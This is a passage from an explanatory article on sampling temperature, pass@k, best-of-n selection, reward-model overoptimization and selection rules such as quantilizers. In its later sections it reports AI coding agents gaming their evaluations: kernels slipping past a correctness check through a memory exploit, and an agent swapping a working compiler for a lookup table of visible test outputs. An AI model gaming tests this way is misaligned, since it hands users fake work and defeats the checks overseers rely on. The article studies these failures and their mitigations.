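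Temperature worked well there because the learning errors were small. In a version of the task where the correct step was hard to identify, accuracy rose from near zero under greedy decoding to about 72% at temperature 1, but the model's routes were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" because it helps the model escape loops without making the correct step any more likely than it was after training.

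The easy action could also be an exploit instead of a loop, and the same arithmetic could then produce the earlier example, in which an exploit at 15% beat 17 honest options at 5% each. Editing the test works on any bug, so it is easy to learn, while a model that can't tell which repair is right has to spread its probability over all of them. A model using greedy decoding would then edit the test even if 85% of the programmers in its training examples had made the correct repair. Pipis and colleagues did not study cheating, but their result suggests one way an exploit could become the top choice without anyone rewarding it.

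Roush and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. On math contest problems, greedy decoding scored 9 to 16 percentage points lower than top-nσ did at every temperature they tested, because its reasoning ended in a loop 50% to 61% of the time. In their fiction tests at temperature 1, one penalty on repeated text cut the share of looping texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but barely changed the quality scores.

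Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. It advises developers who set a low temperature on Gemini 2.5 to get deterministic output to remove the setting when they switch. Google Cloud's prompting guide gives the same warning, which contradicts the common advice to use a low temperature for tasks that need precision. The warning doesn't include a looping rate, so builders can't tell whether 0.8 is nearly as safe as 1.0.

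### Novelty and usefulness

People often describe temperature as a creativity setting. Researchers usually call work creative only if it is both novel and useful, and randomness affects these two qualities differently. For the February bug, counting the days between 1 February and 1 March is a less obvious fix than adding the leap-year rule, but it works for every year. A function that returns a random number is also unusual, but it doesn't fix the bug. A new way of fooling the test is novel too, but it is useful only for getting a good score.

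Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, found only a weak link between temperature and novelty. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2, and thirty-six people compared a sample of the stories with the one from greedy decoding. Each one-unit increase in temperature raised the novelty rating by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and made the stories harder to follow by a similar amount. Stories at high temperatures covered much the same range of content as those at low ones, though a small sample of them was more likely to include something unusual. The study was small, used one prompt and an older model, and used top-k sampling, which limited how strange the stories could get.

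Later work suggests that newer models also have trouble varying their answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity, with scores near 1 for answers that mean almost the same thing. At temperature 1, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p at temperature 2, 61% of pairs of answers were still above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

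*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures overstate how similar the models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains after this correction. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so it isn't clear that people would give much more varied answers.

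The studies agree that models' answers are concentrated. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This concentration matters more to an agent builder than the disagreement does, because ten attempts at a bug are little more useful than one if eight of them try the same fix.

Temperature has little effect when one answer is already far more likely than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to spread its answers over several options in given proportions. At temperature 1, it gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time on average. With two options, doubling the temperature would lower that share only to about 90%.

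Several papers trace this narrowness to training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the preferences that developers use to train models, because the people who supply them tend to favour familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites researchers who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

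If the problem is in the learned probabilities, changing the prompt may work better than raising the temperature, because a new prompt changes the logits themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. The probabilities may not add much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once worked about as well. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* instead has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by asking for a metaphor that most models would not produce. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

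These remedies add novelty, but somebody still has to check that the results are useful. A coding agent that lists five different possible causes of a bug has more options, but some may be wrong, and one may be an excuse to change the test instead of fixing the code.

### One success in k attempts, or k successes in k

How much variety a builder should want depends on what happens to the attempts. Two measures capture the difference. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, then

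$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = s^k$$

Suppose an agent properly repairs the February bug in 70% of attempts. Its pass@5 is then 99.8% and its pass^5 is 16.8%. A developer who can read five patches and keep a good one will almost always get a repair, but a company that runs the agent unattended on five such bugs will usually end up with at least one bad patch.

A higher temperature tends to raise pass@k and lower pass^k, even if the average success rate stays the same. The results below use the earlier example of two equally common kinds of bug, with exploit rates of 20% and 80% at temperature 1. They count any attempt that isn't an exploit as a repair, and are averaged over the two kinds.

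| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Under greedy decoding, the agent always repairs one kind of bug and never the other, so making nine more attempts doesn't change the result. At temperature 2, it repairs the first kind 67% of the time and the second kind 33% of the time. If it makes ten attempts at either kind, at least one almost always succeeds, but all ten almost never do.

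The example leaves out junk tokens, which make every attempt worse as the temperature rises. The best temperature for pass@k is the point where further variety no longer makes up for that damage. Variety has no value when there is only one attempt, so the best temperature is then usually low. With a hundred attempts, a builder can accept many broken ones to get a rare success.

The rule that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for one attempt (pass@1) and 0.8 for a hundred (pass@100). *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) found a similar pattern for Codex, with the best results at 0.6 for ten attempts and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a hundred.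 But *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that 0.8 was already high enough to lower pass@100 for a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) reports the same pattern in a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. At the lowest temperature tested, LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored the same on HumanEval with one attempt or five (45.7%), as in the greedy row of the table. At the fifth of seven temperatures, pass@5 had risen to 59.6% while pass@1 had fallen to 40.2%. At the highest temperature, pass@5 fell to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%.

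A high pass@k helps a builder only if something can pick out the successful attempt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* describes the measure as the result when a judge who already knows the tests chooses the best of *k* samples. An agent's builder usually has only a test suite, which may also accept attempts that tampered with it. Raising the temperature and drawing more attempts could then increase the measured pass@k without producing any more repairs.

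## How choosing the best of many attempts magnifies exploits

Drawing more attempts gives an agent more chances to find both exploits and repairs. How often an exploit reaches the user depends on the rule for choosing among the attempts. The usual rule, best-of-n, draws *n* independent attempts and returns the one with the highest score.

### How far selection can raise a base rate

Suppose one attempt edits the test with probability $p$. As with repeated steps in a trajectory, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts edits it is

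$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

where the inequality is Boole's. Best-of-n can only return an attempt that the agent made, so the chance of returning an edited test can't be higher than this, whatever the scorer. Selection therefore multiplies a base rate by at most $n$. An exploit with a base rate of 1% can rise to 9.6% with ten attempts and to 63.4% with a hundred. As with repeated steps, the total is lower if the 1% is an average and only a few tasks carry the risk.

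Making more attempts can also cancel the benefit of a lower temperature. In a choice between two actions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of an exploit from 2% to 0.04%, but choosing the best of 50 attempts can raise it back to 2%.

Researchers often describe the effect of selection with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\pi$ is the model's own distribution over outputs $y$ and $\pi_n$ is the distribution after best-of-n, it is

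$$D = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Selection never multiplies an output's probability by more than $n$, so $D$ is at most $\ln n$. A closer look gives a tighter limit. If $u$ is an attempt's percentile in the scorer's ranking, the highest of $n$ percentiles has density $n u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$D \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same text, selection changes nothing and $D$ is zero for every $n$.

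The limit on KL divergence is 1.4 nats for ten attempts, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. It grows slowly, but even a small KL divergence is weak protection against a rare exploit. Another way of changing the model could raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to about 87% within 3.6 nats.

### Three cases with the same exploit

How close the chance of ending up with an exploit gets to the ceiling depends on the scorer and on how common proper repairs are. In each row below, the agent produces an exploit in 1% of attempts, and any attempt that is neither an exploit nor a proper repair fails. Each cell gives the chance that the builder ends up with an exploit, followed by the chance of a proper repair.

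| Scorer and honest success rate | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail tests, 10% honest | 1% / 10% | 6.3% / 62.6% | 9.1% / 90.9% | 9.1% / 90.9% |
| Pass/fail tests, 0.01% honest | 1% / 0.01% | 9.6% / 0.1% | 63.1% / 0.6% | 99.0% / 1.0% |
| Graded score with the exploit on top, 10% honest | 1% / 10% | 9.6% / 59.3% | 63.4% / 36.6% | over 99.9% / under 0.1% |

With pass/fail tests, the builder picks at random among the attempts that pass. Let $s$ be the chance that a single attempt passes, honestly or not. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer, and the same formula works for exploits:

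$$P(\text{accepted exploit}) = \frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and $p/s$ is the exploit's share of passing attempts. If honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, $s$ is 11% and the exploit's share is 1 in 11, or 9%, however many attempts the builder draws. But the chance of ending up with an exploit rises from 1% with one attempt to 9% with a hundred, because a single attempt usually fails, while at least one of a hundred almost always passes.

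If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of fixing the bug honestly and a 1% chance of exploiting the tests, exploits make up 99% of passing attempts. A hundred attempts then produce at least one passing exploit 63% of the time and a real fix less than 1% of the time. A builder who keeps sampling until the tests pass will therefore mostly get exploits on hard bugs.

A graded score can favour the exploit even when repairs are common. Suppose the builder ranks passing patches by speed, and returning a hard-coded 29 is faster than working out the leap year. The builder then selects the exploit whenever at least one of the $n$ attempts produces it, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of selecting a repair rises to a peak of 72.5% at 23 attempts, then falls towards zero. With pass/fail tests, extra attempts never lower the chance of a repair.

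### What imperfect tests let through

A real workload mixes easy and hard bugs, so the exploit's share of accepted patches can grow with $n$ even if it is constant on each bug. Suppose an agent's honest success rate per attempt is 50% on half of its bugs and 0.01% on the other half, and the exploit succeeds 1% of the time on both. With one attempt per bug, exploits make up 4% of accepted patches. With a hundred attempts they make up 40%, because nearly all the easy bugs are solved early and most of the additional accepted patches come from the hard ones.

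Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on short Python problems. They accepted code that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then checked it against much larger held-out test sets. Some of the accepted code was wrong, and for several models the share that was wrong rose with the number of attempts. The mistakes they describe look like ordinary bugs. For example, one solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. The formula applies equally to accidental errors and deliberate exploits, since it depends only on how often each passes.

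To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct solution and none for no solution, and deducted points for a wrong solution that passed. With a four-point penalty, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The result varied between model families, and for some the best number was much higher at low penalties, which they could not explain. The models are old now, but any scorer that sometimes accepts wrong work limits the useful number of attempts in the same way.

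That ceiling also limits how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy approaches the share of its passing solutions that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that for several models, this share was below the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single attempt.

A stronger model can achieve better results and produces fewer bad patches, but the same tests catch a smaller fraction of them. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger model's accepted work can still be more reliable. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong answers pass, 15% of its accepted work is wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, 3% of its accepted work is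 wrong.

A stricter scorer can lower the success rate when attempts are few. Iyengar examined agents on SWE-bench Verified whose patches a language model had rated. With a single attempt per issue, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to use when a correct one was rejected.

Asking more judges doesn't always help either. A majority vote improves the accepted work only if it raises the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so the vote didn't improve the accepted work. A third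 of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points.

### Why true quality rises and then falls

Many scorers give a grade instead of a pass or fail. A common one is a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of what happens when a builder selects too hard for high scores from such a model.

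Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts, selected answers with a proxy, and checked the selected answers with the gold model. As $n$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over an ordinary answer followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the best setting were 10 attempts, selection would be worthless by about 740. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, and it still held in a test with up to 60,000.

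For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers it ranks highest. If the score were just true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, though by less than the score suggests. A rare exploit with a top score is one example of a systematic error, and it produces the same rise and fall in the table.

More training data for the reward model delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the attainable gain that grows roughly as

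$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further selection adds risk without adding to the attainable gain. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used up to 8,192 attempts, and found that the peak gain fitted the square root of $\log M$ well. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ itself fitted about as well. If the square-root rule held exactly, 500 times as much data would raise the attainable gain by only 40%.

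*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the fall in true quality to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It presents a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If that is right, a builder can search for the best number of attempts, $n$, without worrying about a second peak.

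The theorem is stated for any true measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that in the graded case one attempt in 100,000 is an outstanding repair that scores even higher than the exploit. The chance of a good result then peaks at 23 attempts, falls below 1% at around 700, and climbs back to 63% at 100,000. The single turning point is guaranteed only if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

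Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall through the scorer's average error. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared difference between the score and true quality over the model's ordinary attempts. Selection multiplies the probability of any attempt by at most $n$, so the average squared error among selected attempts is at most $n\varepsilon^2$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the quality lost compared with an ideal choice is at most

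$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $C$ measures how rarely the model produces good work, so it is 10 for a repair that appears in 10% of attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the first term shrinks because a good attempt is more likely to be among them, and the second grows because selection is more likely to pick an attempt the scorer has misjudged. Suppose the scorer's only error is to rate an exploit 1 instead of 0, and the exploit has a base rate of 1%. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, and at $n=100$ the second term reaches 1, the whole range of the score.

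Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n does lose this much on some tasks, and that even with the ideal $n$ it can lose more than necessary. Again ignoring constants, with a scorer that has $\varepsilon = 0.001$, best-of-n can lose 0.01 in quality, while the best possible method would lose 0.001. Best-of-n falls short because a single number, $n$, controls both how many candidates the builder sees and how much the builder trusts the score.

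### Trusting the score less

Soft best-of-n separates the two by choosing among the attempts at random, with better scores getting better odds. After scoring all $n$ attempts, it picks attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

This is the softmax formula again, applied to finished attempts instead of tokens, with $\lambda$ replacing $1/T$. At $\lambda = 0$ every attempt is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

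Suppose a hundred attempts at the February bug include one exploit that scores 1, ten repairs that score 0.9 and 89 failures that score 0. Best-of-n picks the attempt with the highest score, so it always returns the exploit.

| Setting | Exploit | Repair | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 2.3% | 21.1% | 76.5% |
| λ = 7 | 16.5% | 82.1% | 1.3% |
| λ = 50 | 93.7% | 6.3% | under 0.1% |

The middle setting works well because the gap between a failure and a repair is nine times the gap between a repair and the exploit. A builder can't know that without checking some attempts properly. Khalaf and colleagues offer a tuning procedure, HedgeTune, which works as follows:

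1. Collect a sample of attempts that have both a score and a trustworthy measure of true quality.
2. Convert the scores into percentiles.
3. Calculate the expected true quality for each possible setting of $\lambda$, or of $n$ for ordinary best-of-n.
4. Find the setting where a further increase stops helping.

Applying this procedure to $n$ in the table's graded case gives the 23 attempts found earlier. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading for only the top 5%. With about 50 or more attempts, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy score always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the score.

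For a coding agent, held-out tests could measure true quality. The sample also has to contain the exploit. If the exploit appears in 0.01% of attempts, a thousand attempts have less than a 10% chance of including even one, and without one, HedgeTune's setting would be too greedy.

### Pessimistic selection

In reinforcement learning, the principle of pessimism means giving less credit to a high estimate when there is little evidence behind it. Huang and colleagues built a selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, on this principle. A setting $\beta$ controls how cautious the rule is.

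1. Draw $n$ attempts and score them.
2. Find a cutoff such that the average of $\max(0,\ \text{score} - \text{cutoff})/\beta$ over the attempts equals 1.
3. Use that quantity as each attempt's weight, so that attempts below the cutoff get zero and the rest gain in proportion to their lead over it.
4. Go through a set of attempts one by one, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one extra attempt.

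With the same scores as before and $\beta = 0.05$, the cutoff is about 0.45. An exploit gets a weight of 10.9 and a repair 8.9, so their base rates of 1% and 10% become 11% and 89% of the returned attempts. These figures are almost the same for a thousand attempts as for a million, because the weights depend on $\beta$ and not on $n$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 reduces exploits to 4%, but this is too cautious, because 59% of the returned attempts are then failures.

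Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right $\beta$, the rule achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The practical gains were less clear in tests on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a budget of 8,192 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with an ordinary answer, while the pessimistic rule left it roughly unchanged. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the pessimistic rule or slightly better. Many differences across the experiments were not statistically significant.

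Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this rule is too conservative because it limits all departures from the model's usual output equally. Their method, "caution", lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. It borrows a trick from curiosity-driven exploration, in which a program seeks out situations that it predicts badly, and reverses it:

1. Take the reward model and choose one of its internal layers, which turns each answer into a list of numbers.
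2. Train a small second network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new candidate, measure the prediction error. It tends to be low for familiar kinds of answer and high for unusual ones.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues tested caution on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. When answers were selected with the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. With caution, it peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512 attempts. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, detailed and wrong, and caution dropped it to 996th.

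Most of the improvement seems to have come from the penalty. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3% accuracy on GSM8K at 512 attempts. On two harder sets of problems, this method beat combining the penalty with the reward model.

| Accuracy at 512 attempts | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
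| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The results come from one small model, and mostly from one reward model that was unreliable on the harder problems. They also cover only questions with a single right answer, where an unusual response is often wrong. In code, an unusual repair can work, such as fixing the February bug by counting the days to 1 March, but caution might reject it. Caution would also give little protection against an exploit that the agent uses often, because the second network would have learned to predict it.

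### Majority voting

Voting doesn't use scores. The builder draws several attempts and returns the most common answer, so an exploit has to be frequent to win. If one attempt in a hundred gives the exploit's answer, the chance that at least three of five attempts give it is about 0.001%.

Voting strengthens whatever answer is most common, good or bad. If 60% of attempts give the exploit's answer, it wins 68% of votes among five attempts and about 98% of votes among 101. A rare correct answer is as likely to lose as an equally rare exploit. Iyengar reports that voting among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stalled at about 43% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, although at least one attempt was correct for 98% of them.

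Code is harder to vote on, because two correct patches rarely have the same text. A builder can instead run all the patches on the same inputs and group those that give the same results. For the February bug, a function that hard-codes 29 for 2024 would give a different result from the proper repairs when run on 2028, so it would fall into a separate group. But an agent that edits the test leaves the function unchanged, so its attempt would be grouped with those that fixed nothing. If honest repairs make up only 10% of attempts, the unchanged function could easily win the vote.

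Voting is more useful when failing attempts are filtered out first. If 10% of attempts are honest successes and 1% use the exploit, a hundred attempts contain about ten passing repairs and one passing exploit. If the repairs behave alike, a vote among the passing patches cuts the chance of returning the exploit to well under 1%, compared with 9% when picking one at random. If only 0.01% of attempts were honest successes, the exploit would win the vote.

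### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the best one. This limits how much selection can magnify any behaviour, including one that nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of a program told only to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

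If $P$ is the original distribution over actions and $Q$ is the quantilizer's, then no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $1/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm under the original distribution. This bound holds even if the builder doesn't know what the harm is or which actions lead to it.

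A builder can sample $n$ attempts from a language model and choose one at random from the best $qn$. The chance of choosing an exploit is again at most $p/q$, because the samples contain $np$ exploits on average and each has at most a $1/(qn)$ chance of being chosen. Best-of-n is the extreme case, with $q = 1/n$.

Choosing at random from the top-scoring attempts allows more attempts to be drawn without making the exploit much more likely to be chosen. In the graded case, where the exploit always scores highest, best-of-10 returns a repair 59% of the time and the exploit 9.6% of the time. Choosing at random from the top ten of a hundred attempts returns a repair 82% of the time and the exploit 10% of the time. Under both rules, the exploit is at most ten times as likely to be returned as it is in a single attempt, but the larger pool is much less likely to contain too few repairs.

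The same bound explains why pass/fail tests were fairly safe when honest repairs were common. Choosing at random among passing attempts is quantilizing with $q$ equal to the share that pass. When 10% of attempts succeed honestly, 11% pass, and selection makes exploits at most about nine times as common. When only 0.01% succeed honestly, about 1% pass, and selection can make exploits up to 99 times as common.

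A quantilizer's safety depends on the distribution it starts from. If an agent cheats in most of its attempts, sampling from the top tenth won't make it honest. Sampling this way can also make a one-in-a-million disaster ten times as likely, which may be unacceptable if the harm is large enough. The factor of $1/q$ applies to each selection, so the factors multiply when selection is repeated. If a builder selects from the top tenth at each of three turns, instead of once at the end, an exploit that takes three steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

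## What coding agents do when tests are the target

In theory, choosing the best of *n* attempts can make an exploit up to *n* times as common. The increase measured in experiments with coding agents varies widely, partly because the systems select for different things and researchers count different things as exploits.

### Sakana AI's search for faster code

A clear case of a search finding an exploit comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, described its system for writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system takes an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and looks for a kernel that gives the same result in less time. It searches in rounds:

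1. Several language models propose a batch of four kernels, with random sampling and a range of suggested strategies to vary them.
2. An evaluation program compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures its speed.
3. Up to five correct kernels go into the next prompt, sorted from slowest to fastest, so that the models can infer what made the code faster.

The system produced 30,615 kernels across 250 operations, and the evaluation program accepted 17,481 of them as correct. Sakana AI reported a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 operations where the system matched or beat PyTorch, and individual speedups of 50 times or more on a few.

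An outside user who tested the kernels then discovered that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation program, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version of their report and say it happened in "a small percentage of cases". The company said publicly that it happened in "a number of cases", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

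As in the earlier example of a graded score, the exploit scores highest. A kernel that skips the work is faster than one that does it, so a search for speed will select it whenever it passes the correctness check. The next prompt may then include it as a good example. The search found the exploit even though the models kept returning to similar strategies and the researchers had trouble keeping the proposals diverse.

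Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, measured how much such loopholes inflated speedups. They ran a newer version of the search on 200 tasks from the same benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some were hard-coded for a particular pattern of input, so the new evaluation program tests each kernel on several inputs and starting conditions.

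### Visible and held-out tests

Most builders of coding agents select for passing tests rather than for speed. To measure how misleading a passing score can be, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 large programming tasks. They range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000.

Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, but never sees the held-out tests, which check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure of gaming is the gap between the two pass rates:

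$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several different models. An outer loop called the agent repeatedly and decided which version of the program it should work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three such loops:

- Linear always revises the latest version and returns the last one.
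- Autoresearch also revises one version at a time, but keeps whichever has done best on the visible tests.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent draft, debug or improve a program from there.

Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost every visible test, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

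No loop was best for every agent. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three loops. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of loop matters less than the model's capability.

Selection can make the result worse, as it did in one run where the task was to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later, it used an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test program and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it because it had the higher visible score.

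### Whether more search or more tests closes the gap

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step. The typical gap stayed above zero for every agent, and for Codex and Claude Code it increased in the later steps. The largest gaps also persisted and often grew. This suggests that the gaps didn't exist only because the agents hadn't finished, since more search should then have closed them.

Part of that growth may be arithmetic. The gap can't be larger than the visible score, so a program that passes few visible tests has a small gap. If a program improves from 50% on the visible tests and 45% on the held-out ones to 100% and 70%, it becomes much more useful, but its gap grows from 5 points to 30. The compiler run is stronger evidence of harm, because the search replaced a working program with a useless one.

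The same caution applies to *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team. It labelled a GPU kernel as gaming if it ran faster than the original in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with this result rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100. Some of the increase could come from the search finding more kernels that were faster in isolation, including legitimate ones. A real improvement to one small operation may not measurably speed up the training of a full model.

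The team also tried having the agent review its own search for signs of gaming. On the kernel tasks, reviewing after a randomly chosen 15% of steps cut the gaming rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't help. The uneven pattern suggests chance played a part. On a second set of problems, reviewing after every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Adding visible tests also had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to, but may not help when combining them is too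 hard for it.

### Why a gap is not always cheating

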